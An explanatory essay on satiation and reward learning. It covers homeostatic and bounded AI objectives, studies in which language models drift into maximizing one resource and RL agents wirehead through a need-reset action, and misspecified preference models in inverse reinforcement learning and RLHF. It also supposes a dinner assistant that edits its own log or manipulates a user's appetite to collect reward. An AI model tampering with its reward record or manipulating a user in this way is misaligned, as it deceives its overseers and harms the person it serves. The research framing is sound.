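A similar difficulty arises for much of what people enjoy. Keramati and Gutkin say that their theory applies only to rewards with a corresponding regulatory system, and they leave social rewards and novelty as a challenge for later work. A physiologist can measure how short of water someone is, but hearing a favourite song has no known set point, so boredom with music is also outside the theory.

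Inventing a "song level" with a set point, as with the woman's pizza, would not explain how much she enjoys the song, because we would have to infer the set point from that enjoyment. Keramati and Gutkin wanted to avoid this kind of circular definition, in which animals seek reward and reward is whatever animals seek. A song level would also not explain why people enjoyed a song more after recalling other artists.

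Even at dinner, bodily need explains only part of satiation. If the assistant's reward were the woman's energy balance, the assistant would learn to order the right amount of food, but it would have no reason to replace a pizza with a salad with the same number of calories.

### Bounded rewards for artificial agents

A designer can give an artificial agent needs, even though it has no body to keep alive. In *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing*, Pihlakas (2024) argues that bounded objectives are safer. An agent that gains from every additional unit of food always has a reason to take more, but one that is penalized for having too much should stop once it has enough. Pihlakas expects bounded objectives to reduce the incentive for extreme actions, and perhaps also the effects of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being good when people make it a target.

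Giving an agent several needs should also keep it from neglecting one for another, because extra food does not make up for a lack of water. Pihlakas would treat many safety goals similarly, as soft constraints. The agent could accept a small deviation from one of them to serve its other goals, but the penalty would rise exponentially as the deviation grew.

To test whether agents can learn such behaviour, Pihlakas built a set of grid worlds, simple environments in which an agent moves between squares. In one, the agent loses points if its store of food or drink is too low or too high. Another adds gold coins, which the agent can collect without limit, so a good agent has to gather gold without going hungry or thirsty.

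A simulation by Keramati and Gutkin gives some support to the idea that needs keep an agent away from extremes. They started 100,000 agents 30 units from the set point, with no knowledge of which actions were good. Over 1,500 trials, none got further than 61 units from the set point, about twice the starting distance. The agents tended to turn back by chance before they had gone far, and then learned from the increase in their drive. But the simulated agents could not die. Whether a real agent could safely learn this way depends on how much deviation it can survive.

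The argument for bounded objectives is also incomplete, because a limit on how much food an agent can usefully eat doesn't limit how much it may do to secure its future supply. An agent that has enough food today could still hoard more or keep others away from the source if it cares about very small risks of going hungry later.

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) later tested whether two language models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, could keep to bounded goals in text versions of such tasks. In the version with two needs, the model chose how much of each resource to consume, while random changes moved both levels. Its instructions gave the target levels, and after each step it received the new levels and a reward that fell if it consumed too much. Each model had ten trials of 100 steps on each task.

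Both models could usually keep a single need near its target. With two needs, they often began well and then started to maximize one of them. In one trial, GPT-4o mini raised its consumption of one resource by about 5 units at a time, until it was taking 325 units in a single step and was almost 11,000 above the target. In a separate task with two resources that had diminishing returns, Claude 3.5 Haiku once switched from an even split to taking only one of them for the rest of the trial. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, report that a hint about balancing the resources helped considerably on that task but did not prevent every failure.

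The models may have failed because they copied their own recent actions, or because they lost track of one need while attending to the other. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggested both explanations but did not test them. They also published examples instead of failure rates, so it is hard to tell how common the failures were. And since they gave the models rewards as text without training on them, the experiment tested whether a model could follow a bounded goal, not whether training on a bounded reward makes an agent safer.

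### An agent that can reset its own needs

In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, a preprint from November, Metoyer (2026) trained agents on a homeostatic reward to address that question. In the main task, DoorKey, an agent in a small grid world has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The sooner it reaches the goal, the more it earns, up to 1.

Metoyer also gave the agent three needs, which it could relieve by seeing new parts of the grid, picking up objects, and opening or closing doors. Each need starts at 0.5 and grows at every step up to a maximum of 1. The drive is the sum of the squared needs, so it starts at 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. By the telescoping argument, the agent can earn at most 0.75 from relieving its needs, with or without discounting.

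Some agents could also use an action that reset all three needs to zero. Using this action is a form of wireheading, in which an agent tampers with its own reward channel instead of doing what the reward was meant to encourage. The agents learned with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. Metoyer counted a run as solved if the agent reached the goal in at least 90% of episodes near the end of training.

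Agents with the reset action solved DoorKey in 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In a second task, which also involved a key and a locked door, agents succeeded in 0 of 20 runs with the action and 20 of 20 without it. The table gives the DoorKey results for one rate of need growth, with 20 runs per row.

| Rewards and actions | Runs solved |
|---|---|
| Task reward only | 11 |
| Task and homeostatic reward, no reset | 20 |
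| Both rewards, free reset | 1 |
| Both rewards, reset costs 0.01 | 3 |
| Both rewards, reset costs 0.1 | 20 |
| Both rewards, reset costs 1 | 20 |

The homeostatic reward helped agents learn when they could not reset it, but agents that could reset it freely did worse than agents with no homeostatic reward.

Solving the task was still the best way to earn reward, but the agents failed to learn to do it. An episode that doesn't reach the goal can earn at most 0.75. Metoyer sampled 200 layouts of DoorKey and found that on every one, an agent could earn at least 1.46 by using the reset once or twice and still reaching the goal. Metoyer did this check after the experiments, and it assumes an agent that can see the whole grid, while the trained agents saw only the area in front of them.

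The agents did not come to rely mainly on the reset either. They chose almost at random among seven actions, and at the slower rate of need growth they used the reset less often than chance. They got the key in 73–92% of episodes but opened the door in only 14–17%.

Metoyer suggests that random behaviour was already too rewarding. An agent that acts at random in a 640-step episode would reset its needs about 91 times, which keeps them low throughout. The trained agents collected 93–96% of the maximum homeostatic reward this way. These frequent small rewards may have masked the rare reward for reaching the goal. Metoyer did not test this explanation, but the training records fit it. In 77 runs, the agent reached the goal at some point but failed to solve the task by the end. It had partly learned the task before failing in only 7 of these runs. In the others, it probably reached the goal by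 luck and never learned to repeat it.

Some agents without the reset developed another bad habit of repeatedly dropping the key and picking it up again to relieve the same need. This was more common when needs grew faster, rising from 4 of 20 runs to 18 of 20 between two of the growth rates. The habit did not improve their return, because it left the other two needs almost completely unmet. At the fastest rate, these agents averaged a discounted return of −0.94. The algebra showing that an agent can't gain by letting a need grow in order to relieve it applies to the best policy, and a learner may settle on a much worse one. In the second task, though, agents gave up the habit during training.

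These results come from one recent preprint that used two small grid worlds and essentially one configuration of one algorithm. Metoyer did not vary how strongly PPO encourages random exploration, which could matter a great deal because the failed agents acted almost at random. Metoyer preregistered 23 hypotheses and reports that 9 failed, including the prediction that agents would keep resetting and neglect the task at a reset penalty of 0.1. The experiments show that a cap on reward is not enough to protect a task from a learner that can easily fill its own needs, but they don't show that homeostatic rewards are generally dangerous.

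The dinner assistant could have a similar weakness if its reward depended on the woman's needs as recorded in its own log. Editing the log to record that she had eaten well would work like the reset. The assistant could also influence her actual appetite, which affects her interests as well as the accuracy of the reward. Penalizing the assistant for each edit might work, as it did in DoorKey, but the designer would have to guess a large enough penalty. Letting only the woman and the restaurants write to the log would be safer.

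## What goes wrong when a learner assumes that the reward is fixed?

An assistant usually has to estimate how much someone likes each dish from what she has ordered for herself. Suppose it offers the woman pizza or salad every evening for two weeks, and she picks whichever she would enjoy more that night. On Monday, pizza is worth 3 to her and salad 2, so she has pizza. On Tuesday, pizza would be worth only 1, so she has salad. By Wednesday, pizza is back up to 2 and salad has fallen to 0, so she has pizza again. She keeps alternating, for a total of seven pizzas and seven salads.

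To turn such choices into rewards, most programs assume that people usually choose the better option but sometimes slip. In the standard formula, which psychologists and economists call the Luce–Shepard choice rule, the probability of choosing option i is

P(i) = exp(βrᵢ) / [exp(βr₁) + exp(βr₂) + …]

where rᵢ is the fixed reward of option i. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, call β the rationality constant. When β is 0, every option is equally likely, and as β grows, the person chooses the best option almost every time. With β = 1, someone whose rewards for pizza and salad were always 3 and 2 would choose pizza 73% of the time.

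The woman chose pizza half the time, and the formula gives that result only if the two rewards are equal. The learner therefore infers that she likes pizza and salad equally. Under its estimates, every sequence of pizzas and salads is equally good, so eating pizza every day is an optimal plan. In the long run, that plan gives her a reward of −1 a day, about 2.17 less than the 1.17 she would get by alternating.

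A small difference in estimated reward is enough to make the assistant choose the bad plan. If the record ran for a fifteenth day, it would contain eight pizzas and seven salads, and the estimated rewards would differ by ln(8/7), about 0.13. Pizza every day would then be the only optimal plan.

The estimate of zero is also wrong as an average of her preferences. Once she has settled into alternating, she enjoys pizza more by 2.33 on the nights she orders it and salad more by 0.33 on the nights she orders that, so on average she prefers pizza by 1. But the record shows only what she chose each evening, not how strongly she preferred it, so a night when she badly wants pizza counts the same as a night when she slightly prefers salad.

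The learner would go wrong even if she chose perfectly. Suppose soup is also available and she follows the best four-day cycle, which is pizza, salad, pizza, soup. Pizza makes up half of her dinners, and salad and soup a quarter each. With β = 1, the learner would rate pizza higher than both salad and soup by ln 2, or about 0.69, so it would order pizza every day.

### What the order of the dinners reveals

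The learner multiplies the probabilities of the separate choices, so their order doesn't affect its estimates. Seven pizzas followed by seven salads would give the same estimates as strict alternation between the two.

The fitted model perfectly matches how often she chose each dish, but not the order in which she chose them. If the rewards are equal, each dinner is like a coin flip, and she should repeat the previous night's dish about half the time. In fourteen dinners she had thirteen chances to repeat a dish and never did. Under the model, the probability of that is 1 in 8,192.

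A designer could catch this by counting repeats, though the check takes longer for people with less regular habits. If someone repeats last night's dish 40% of the time instead of 50%, a standard test at the 5% level would detect the difference only about half the time, even with 96 pairs of consecutive dinners, or about three months of orders.

The learner can also mistake her regularity for randomness. Suppose she has told the designer that she values pizza at 3 and salad at 2, and the learner uses her orders only to estimate β. If she orders the two equally often, the best fit is β = 0, which means that her choices don't depend on what she likes. An assistant that relied on this estimate would treat her request for salad tonight as random and send pizza instead.

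Steinhardt and Evans describe a similar failure in a post on inverse reinforcement learning with wrong models of people. In their example, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and does it on the last day. One program assumes that she plans well except for random noise. After six days of waiting, it assigns a very high probability to her hardly caring about the task. When she finishes on the ninth day, its estimate returns to roughly where it started, because the program now attributes the whole sequence to noise. A second program allows for the possibility that Alice gives too much weight to immediate costs, and it never assigns a high probability to her not caring.

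In both cases, the program has a noise setting, so it can treat a pattern it can't otherwise explain as random variation. The dinner assistant would therefore report that the woman is hard to predict instead of reporting an error.

### Asking at the wrong moment

Learning from ratings instead of choices can make the error worse, even though ratings show how much she enjoys each dish. Suppose the assistant asks her to rate every dinner while she is alternating. She accurately rates pizza 1.67 and salad 0.67. If the program treats these ratings as fixed rewards, it predicts that pizza every day would be worth 1.67 a day, compared with 1.17 for alternating. It then clearly favors pizza every day, which is the worse plan, whereas with only her choices it rated the two plans equally.

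The ratings are misleading because she eats pizza only on evenings when she is ready for it. If the assistant switched to pizza every day, her next three ratings would be 1.67, 0.33 and −0.33. A program that assumes fixed rewards would have to attribute the drop to something other than satiation, perhaps noise, a change of taste or a bad pizzeria.

The answer also depends on what she ate the night before. The table shows how much she would expect to enjoy each dish on three different evenings, assuming she had eaten neither dish recently apart from the previous night's meal. It also shows how often she would choose pizza according to the standard formula with β = 1.

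| When the program asks | Pizza | Salad | Chance of choosing pizza |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pizza or salad lately | 3 | 2 | 73% |
| The night after a pizza | 1 | 2 | 27% |
| The night after a salad | 3 | 0 | 95% |

A program that always asked on the same kind of evening would get consistent answers, and the consistency could give its designer false confidence.

Hunger causes a related bias. Suppose that skipping lunch adds 2 to her enjoyment of every dish, and a heavy lunch subtracts 2. Her preference between pizza and salad stays the same, since both change by the same amount, but her preference between soup and no dinner would reverse. With β = 1, she would order soup 95% of the time when she is hungry and it is worth 3 to her, and 27% of the time when she is full and it is worth −1. In reality, a heavy lunch might put her off pizza more than salad, which would also change how she ranks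 the dishes.

People tend to open a food-delivery app when they are hungry, so the app's log would overstate how much they generally want food. A program that learned from the log and then placed orders itself would send dinners on evenings when a user would not have opened the app. Ratings of orange syrup from Cabanac's fasting participants would have misled a program in the same way.

### Good predictions from a bad model

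A model is misspecified when it cannot describe the process that produced the data, and good predictions can hide this. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks will predict 99% of their actions correctly. A model that includes the goal could do better by only one percentage point, and a few small mistakes about how the person pursues it would cancel that advantage.

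In an even more extreme case, the assistant's log covers only Fridays, when the woman always orders pizza. After a week, almost all of her satiation has gone, and each pizza is worth 2.97. A fixed reward of 3 predicts every order correctly and every rating to within 0.03. But if the assistant took over all her dinners and ordered pizza every day, each pizza would eventually be worth −1. Testing the model on more Fridays would not reveal the problem, because it fails only on a plan that the data do not contain.

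Steinhardt and Evans suggest finding the predictions most closely tied to the reward and focusing on getting those right. Here, those would be predictions about what happens when she eats the same dish on consecutive days.

Misspecification sometimes does less damage. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* whether a nearly correct model of human behaviour leads to a nearly correct reward. They measured the model's error by its KL divergence from the person's real behaviour, which is zero when the model gives each action its true probability and grows as the model's probabilities get further from the true ones.

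Hong and colleagues first show that, for any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, such as steering angles, they can construct a hypothetical person whose behaviour is as close to the model as we like, but whose true reward is far from the one the program infers. They do this by changing the person's behaviour at exactly the actions in the data. Since these are isolated points among infinitely many actions, the change barely affects the overall divergence, but it greatly changes what the data imply about the reward. They consider such a coincidence unlikely in practice. The construction also needs continuous actions, so it doesn't apply to choosing among a few dishes on a dinner menu.

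Their second result gives a guarantee:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model

The average is over the situations the person encounters. The constant c comes from assuming strong log-concavity, which means roughly that the logarithm of an action's probability curves downward by at least a certain amount as the reward parameters change. Under this assumption, an action that becomes less attractive as a parameter rises cannot become more attractive again as the parameter rises further. For example, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding should never lead them to choose vanilla.

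Hong and colleagues tested how the accuracy of a model of the player affects the estimate of the reward. They used grid worlds and Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. They simulated people who were short-sighted or misunderstood how the environment worked, and also recorded the play of 10 real people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash too early. In every case, a more accurate model led to a more accurate estimate. In Lunar Lander, the unknown reward was a single number, the position of the landing pad.

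The guarantee is less reassuring when preferences satiate. The woman would settle into the same alternation if fresh pizza were better or worse than fresh salad by anything up to 1.33. Within that range, her choices do not depend on the rewards, which violates the guarantee's assumption. The guarantee also concerns the distance between the estimated and true reward parameters. A learner could estimate her fresh enjoyment of every dish perfectly and still order pizza every day, because its reward function has no parameter for satiation.

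Chan and colleagues used simulations to test more directly what happens when a program leaves out part of how people choose. They simulated people with various biases, such as short-sightedness or excessive optimism, in small, randomly generated decision problems. A program that treated these people as merely noisy sometimes did worse than if it had learned nothing and kept its initial guess. A program that modelled the right kind of bias did better than one that assumed noise, even if it got the size of the bias somewhat wrong. When the program modelled the bias correctly, it learned more about rewards from some biased people than from perfectly rational ones.

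The woman's choices aren't irrational, and they seem erratic only if a program doesn't track her satiation. The simulations suggest that even a rough estimate of how quickly she recovers would be much better than none. A learner that accounted for satiation would also interpret her alternation more cautiously. Given λ = 4 and ρ = 0.5, it would infer only that fresh pizza and fresh salad are within 1.33 of each other. It could learn which she prefers from her first order after a holiday.

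### Comparing sequences

A designer can also ask her to compare short sequences of dinners. Suppose she has eaten neither dish lately and can have pizza on Monday and salad on Tuesday, or the reverse. Each sequence is worth 5 to her over the two days. A fixed reward also gives them equal totals, so the standard model predicts that she will choose each half the time. But she may consistently prefer to have the pizza first, because another pizza on Wednesday would then be worth 2 to her, rather than 1 if she had eaten pizza on Tuesday.

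People seem to consider where a sequence leaves them. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* tested this with a game in which a delivery van drives around a grid, collecting coins and avoiding obstacles on the way to its destination. Fifty people learned the rules and then compared pairs of short drives, giving 1,812 preferences. The researchers measured how well different models predicted these preferences using cross-entropy loss, where lower is better. Random guessing scored 0.69, a model based on the total reward during each drive scored 0.62, and a model based on regret scored 0.57.

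The regret model does better because it includes the value of the van's position at the start and end of each drive. When the researchers held the difference in total reward constant, people still tended to prefer the drive that improved the van's position more. For example, a drive might collect no coins but bring the van close to its destination.

However, replacing summed reward with regret would not by itself fix the dinner assistant, because regret also predicts an even split if the state leaves out recent dinners. The game also did not test satiation, since a coin was worth the same every time the van reached it.

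Comparisons between dishes also leave the overall level of reward unknown. If we add 10 to the reward of every dish, the differences between dishes stay the same, and so do the predicted choices. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* proves that such a shift can change the best policy in tasks that may end at different times. The assistant likewise cannot learn whether the woman would rather skip dinner than eat another pizza unless it includes "no dinner" among the options.

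In the best-known uses of feedback to train language models, people compare single responses rather than sequences of them. This may create a problem like the one with Friday pizzas. A joke or a flattering opening might deserve a high rating the first time someone reads it but annoy them by the tenth conversation. If readers tire of a style, ratings of first encounters would overvalue it. The opposite bias is also possible, because a paid rater who reads hundreds of similar responses in a day may be more tired of the style than any ordinary user. Either way, researchers cannot separate a response's quality from its novelty using a single rating unless they also know what the rater has recently read.

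Asking people to compare longer conversations would help, but Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues write in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* that, to their knowledge, developers have not yet widely used such comparisons in training. In their own experiments, which used a version of the delivery game, they tried to make people's answers fit a chosen preference model by displaying the relevant totals, training people to calculate them, or changing the question. Displaying the totals and training people both worked when people stayed in the same game, but changing the question had smaller and less consistent effects.

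The wording of the dinner assistant's question matters. The woman could reasonably answer salad to "Which would you like tonight?" and pizza to "Which would you like more often?" But getting people to answer in the way a model assumes doesn't make the model right. In the experiments, people learned a fixed reward function before giving their preferences, so they had a correct table of values to apply. If a designer trained the woman to add up fixed scores for dishes, her answers would fit the program better but reveal less about her satiation. Even in the delivery game, training people to compare total rewards made their answers fit that model, but the reward functions learned from those answers performed comparatively poorly.

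### Other reasons for variety

Satiation is an obvious explanation for why the woman never repeats a dish, but several others would fit the same log. She might order in advance and choose some of each because she doesn't know what she will feel like. She might be curious about a new salad bar. She might follow a menu that assigns dishes to days. Or the account might belong to two people who take turns ordering, one who always wants pizza and one who always wants salad.

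More data of the same kind may not help, because a year of unbroken alternation is just as likely if two people take turns as if one person satiates. An interruption does help. Suppose she has pizza on Monday and salad on Tuesday, but the pizzeria is closed on Wednesday and she has soup. The table shows what we would expect on Thursday under each explanation, and how the assistant should respond if that explanation is correct.

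| Reason for alternating | Thursday's dinner | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
| Satiation | Pizza, which she has not had since Monday | Space out each dish |
| Uncertainty about future taste | Salad, because she ordered it in advance | Let her choose each evening |
| Curiosity | Whichever dish she knows less about | Offer variety until she has found her favourite |
| A menu tied to dates | Salad, because it is a salad day | Follow the menu, or ask why she has it |
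| Two people taking turns | Salad, because it is the salad lover's turn | Find out who is eating |

Three of the explanations predict salad, so the designer would need further tests to separate them. For instance, the designer could test for uncertainty by letting her choose on the day. Observation alone would be enough to detect a weekly menu, because a week has an odd number of days. If she has pizza on Monday, Wednesday, Friday and Sunday, the menu gives her pizza again on the next Monday. Several explanations may also be true at once. For example, she may have written the menu to space out her pizzas.

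Research on accident-prone people raised a closely related problem in the 1940s, and economists later took it up. People who have experienced something such as an accident or unemployment are often more likely to experience it again. Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, distinguishes two explanations. In true state dependence, the experience itself raises the risk of a repeat, perhaps because an unemployed person loses skills. In spurious state dependence, people differ in some lasting, unmeasured way, and past unemployment only shows who was already at greater risk.

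Heckman illustrates the difference with urns of red and black balls, where drawing a red ball stands for experiencing the event. If everyone has a different mix of balls and puts each ball back after drawing it, a person's past draws help predict their next one but don't affect it. If everyone starts with the same mix and adds red balls after drawing a red one, each red draw makes later red draws more likely. Satiation is like removing some red balls after drawing a red one and gradually putting them back.

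Differences between people can hide satiation completely. Suppose a delivery company has equal numbers of two kinds of customer, and every customer is 20 percentage points less likely to order pizza if they had it the night before.

| Customers | Share of dinners that are pizza | Chance of pizza after pizza | Chance of pizza after another dish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza lovers | 75% | 70% | 90% |
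| Others | 25% | 10% | 30% |
| Everyone together | 50% | 55% | 45% |

In the combined data, eating pizza appears to make people want more of it. Most of the people who had pizza last night are pizza lovers, and this outweighs the satiation each of them feels. A company that learned a single reward function for all its customers could conclude that repeating pizza is a good idea.

To avoid this mistake, Heckman recommends following individuals over time and estimating a separate baseline for each. A snapshot of many people on one day isn't enough. Steinhardt and Evans point out that snapshots are much more common, and that records of one person's online behaviour leave out whatever she does offline. In the assistant's case, the records would leave out the calzone at lunch. In Heckman's data on married women's employment, ignoring differences between the women greatly exaggerated the effect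 of past work on present work. After he allowed for those differences, the effect was still substantial for women past their childbearing years but weak for younger women.

Short individual records can create the opposite illusion, that people satiate when they don't. Suppose many people flip a fair coin each night to choose between pizza and salad, and we watch each of them for three nights. For everyone who has pizza on at least one of the first two nights, we calculate the share of those pizza nights that are followed by another. These individual rates average about 42%, not 50%. A designer who compares each person only with her own brief history could easily mistake that shortfall for satiation.

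The start of a record also causes trouble, because it doesn't show what the person had just been consuming, which depends on her tastes. Simonov, Dubé and colleagues (2020), in *State-Dependent Demand Estimation with Initial Conditions Correction*, estimate the missing starting point along with the other unknowns. In simulations, their method recovered the true values even from fairly short records. It assumes that prices and choices have already settled into a stable pattern, which is plausible for groceries that people have bought for years but less so for a restaurant someone has just discovered.

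Unmeasured influences can also change over time. A spell of cold weather might make the woman want pizza for a week, which would look as if each pizza led to the next. *State dependence and alternative explanations for consumer inertia* (Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi, 2010) examined this possibility for packaged goods, where shoppers tend to buy the brand they bought last time. The tendency persisted after allowing flexibly for differences in taste between shoppers, and shifts in taste that lasted for a while did not explain it. Buying a brand seemed to make people more likely to buy it again.

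Satiation would produce the opposite pattern, but the two can coexist. A shopper may stay with one brand of yogurt while rotating the flavours. A program that recorded only brands would learn that she likes repetition, while one that recorded only flavours would learn that she likes variety.

### Preferences and mistakes

Suppose the assistant learned exactly what the woman would choose after every possible history of dinners. It could predict that eating pizza would make her less likely to choose pizza the next day, but it couldn't tell whether this was good for her, because people's choices depend on both what they want and how well they choose.

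Any pattern of choices fits many combinations of a person's reward function and her way of choosing. She may satiate, as in the running example, and choose the dish she will enjoy more each evening. Or she may get a reward of 3 from pizza every night but wrongly expect to tire of it. She might also prefer to repeat dishes but always choose the dinner she will enjoy less. All three women would leave the same log of choices, but the first should alternate, while the other two would be better off eating pizza every night.

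The third woman seems absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that preferring the simplest explanation cannot rule her out. "She always chooses what she will enjoy most" and "she always chooses what she will enjoy least" are about equally simple descriptions of how someone chooses, and they predict the same behaviour if every reward in one has the opposite sign in the other.

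The designer therefore has to assume something about how the woman's choices relate to her interests. Most people would readily assume that she doesn't systematically choose what she enjoys least. The second woman is harder to rule out, because people often misjudge what they will enjoy later. Her ratings after each meal could distinguish her from the first woman, but only if the designer assumes that the ratings reflect how much she enjoyed the food.

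## How accurately do people's choices reflect their own satiation?

If people often misjudge their own satiation, the assistant has less reason to trust the woman's orders. Psychologists study this by comparing what people choose, what they predict they will enjoy, how they rate an experience while it lasts, and what they remember of it later. These four measures often differ.

Some of this research is about satiation itself, but much of it is about hunger, the weather or possessions. These also change what people want, so that research applies to satiation only by analogy.

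### Forecasting from the present state

People who shop for food when they are hungry tend to buy too much. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, explain this as an example of projection bias. People know roughly how their tastes will change but underestimate the size of the change, so their forecasts stay too close to what they want now. In the simplest version of the model, the forecast is a weighted average:

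forecast = (1 − π) × utility in the future state + π × utility in the present state

When π is 0, the forecast is correct. When π is 1, the person expects her tastes to stay exactly as they are. (The symbol π comes from Baucells and Sarin, who apply the same average to the satiation level. In the dinner example the two versions agree, because enjoyment falls in a straight line as satiation rises.)

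Suppose π is 0.4 and the woman has not had pizza lately. If she imagines eating it on three successive evenings, she expects her enjoyment to be 3, 1.8 and 1.2, but the true values are 3, 1 and 0. If she has just finished a pizza when the assistant asks how much she would enjoy another in a week, she expects 1.4, but the true value is 2.97. The same bias makes her underestimate satiation when she has not had pizza lately and recovery when she is satiated.

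In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) tested for such a bias with 200 people at their workplaces in Amsterdam. Each person chose a free snack to be delivered a week later, from healthy options (apples and bananas) and unhealthy ones (crisps, nuts and chocolate bars). Some people chose right after lunch, when most would be full, and others late in the afternoon, when most would be hungry. The researchers told each person which of these two times the snack would arrive. When they brought the snacks, they let everyone choose again. The last column of the table is calculated from the rates at which people switched.

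| State when choosing in advance | State at delivery | Unhealthy snack, chosen in advance | Unhealthy snack, chosen at delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Hungry | 78% | 92% |
| Full | Hungry | 56% | 88% |
| Hungry | Full | 42% | 82% |
| Full | Full | 26% | 70% |

People allowed for how hungry they would be, but not enough. If we treat the first and last rows as correct forecasts, people whose hunger was going to change adjusted their choices by only 58% to 69% of the full difference, which corresponds to a π of roughly 0.3 to 0.4.

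The last two columns show a separate effect. People who were full on both occasions had no change in hunger to forecast, yet the share choosing an unhealthy snack rose from 26% when they chose in advance to 70% when they chose immediately. Read and van Leeuwen attribute this to the extra weight people give to immediate pleasure. An advance choice therefore partly reflects what someone thinks she ought to eat. Even if the woman forecast her appetite perfectly, her log might make her look fonder of salad if she planned her dinners a week ahead than if she ordered each evening.

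A coffee mug experiment reviewed by Loewenstein and colleagues suggests a similar degree of bias. People given a mug wanted an average of $6.37 to sell it, while people without one would pay only $1.85. The experimenters then rewarded each group for accurately guessing the other's price. Owners guessed that buyers would pay $3.93, and buyers guessed that owners would ask for $4.39. Both guesses were off by a little under half the gap between the actual prices, in the direction of the guesser's own price. But these people were predicting how others felt, which may be harder than predicting their own future feelings.

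Researchers have also looked for projection bias in sales records, often using the weather. Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang (2007), in *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders*, estimate that if the temperature on the day of an order is 30°F lower, the buyer of a cold-weather item is 3.95% more likely to return it. Some buyers presumably ordered a warm coat mainly because they were cold that day. *Projection Bias in the Car and Housing Markets*, which uses more than 40 million vehicle sales and 4 million house sales, finds that the weather at the time of purchase strongly affects whether people buy convertibles and four-wheel-drive cars.

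Sales records are weaker evidence about the cause. A hot day might lead people to expect a hot summer, or it might draw their attention to convertibles. Buchheim and Kolaska discuss both explanations alongside projection bias. They studied advance tickets for an outdoor cinema because buyers can easily see that only the weather on the night of the film will matter.

Projection bias can also make people buy things too often. Loewenstein and colleagues point out that someone with a single chance to buy a durable good is as likely to miss a good purchase as to make a bad one. With many chances, she needs to be unusually keen only once to buy it, and a purchase is usually harder to undo than to make. If the woman thinks about buying a pizza oven every week, she may eventually buy it on an evening when she badly wants pizza. A program that inferred her average desire for pizza from that purchase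 would overestimate it.

The theory assumes that people at least predict the direction of change correctly. Loewenstein and colleagues mention noise as the only possible exception they know of, because people expect to get used to it but tend to become more irritated by it. Kahneman and Snell's 1992 yogurt study looks like another exception, because people wrongly expected to like the yogurt less after eating it repeatedly.

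### Planning too much variety

Researchers disagree about which way people misjudge satiation. Baucells and Sarin write that people underestimate it, for example when they buy a three-day museum pass and soon tire of museums. Read and van Leeuwen cite Kahneman and Snell's work on music and food as evidence that people greatly overestimate it. Kahneman and Snell also found little or no correlation between the changes in liking that individuals predicted and those they later reported, so a designer could not correct such forecasts by adding the same amount to everyone's.

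Most of the evidence that people overestimate satiation comes from studies of choosing in advance. In Itamar Simonson's 1990 research, people who chose several items at once picked more variety than people who chose each item just before consuming it. Psychologists call this the diversification bias. Galak and colleagues give the example of a shopper who buys a week's supply of yogurt, adds some vanilla to her favourite strawberry, and has vanilla left over at the end of the week.

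Projection bias alone would have the opposite effect. If the shopper has not had yogurt lately, she would underestimate how tired she will get of strawberry and buy too little vanilla. In 1995, Daniel Read and George Loewenstein proposed a different explanation called time contraction, in which people planning a week of snacks imagine eating them in quick succession and forget that their appetite will recover in between. When Read and Loewenstein drew people's attention to the gaps between snacks, the predicted desire for variety shrank but did not disappear.

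If this explanation is right, the bias should vanish when there are no gaps between items. Galak and colleagues tested this in 2011 by having 70 students choose ten pieces of classical music from a library of nine, with repeats allowed. Some chose the whole list in advance, while others chose each piece just before hearing it. With a two-minute gap between pieces, students who chose in advance picked more variety and were less satisfied with the music than those who chose as they went. Without gaps, the two groups picked about the same amount of variety and were about equally satisfied.

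Variety alone does not prove a mistake, so the difference in satisfaction matters, but variety may not have caused that difference. In the same researchers' experiment with 16 beach photographs, students who chose in advance picked 9.63 different photographs on average, compared with 9.06 for those who chose as they went. Average enjoyment, on a scale from −4 to 4, was −0.06 for those who chose in advance and 1.34 for the others. About half an extra photograph seems unlikely to explain such a large gap. Making a choice now and then may have relieved the boredom of waiting, which would also explain why the groups differed little when there was no waiting.

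People can also choose too much variety when they aren't planning ahead. In 1999, Ratner, Kahn and Kahneman found that people sometimes switched to songs they liked less, even though they enjoyed repeating a favourite more.

### Taking too few breaks

People who underestimate how much a pause restores their enjoyment have little reason to wait. In *Slow Down! Insensitivity to Rate of Consumption Leads to Avoidable Satiation*, Galak, Kruger and Loewenstein (2013) report two experiments with a favourite snack and two with an enjoyable video game in which people consumed too quickly and tired of the snack or game sooner than they would have at a slower pace. Kruger adds in *Delayed Gratification and Chocolate Kisses* that people who set their own pace had less pleasure than people given a slower pace by the researchers. Galak said in Science Update's *Haste vs. Happiness* (2012) that people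 usually ate about twice as fast as they could have.

So the same misjudgement can cause both too much variety and too little spacing. If the woman thinks waiting hardly helps, she will see no point in delaying her next pizza and will rely on salad to keep her dinners enjoyable.

A fast pace is not always a mistake, though. Gaps made the whole session less enjoyable in the 2011 experiments, and waiting takes time that people could spend on something else. An assistant that saw someone eat quickly would need to know the alternative before concluding that she was spoiling her own enjoyment.

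### Choosing one meal at a time

Even someone who knows exactly how much she will enjoy tonight's dinner can choose badly if she ignores how it will affect her enjoyment of tomorrow's. Considering each choice separately is called narrow bracketing.

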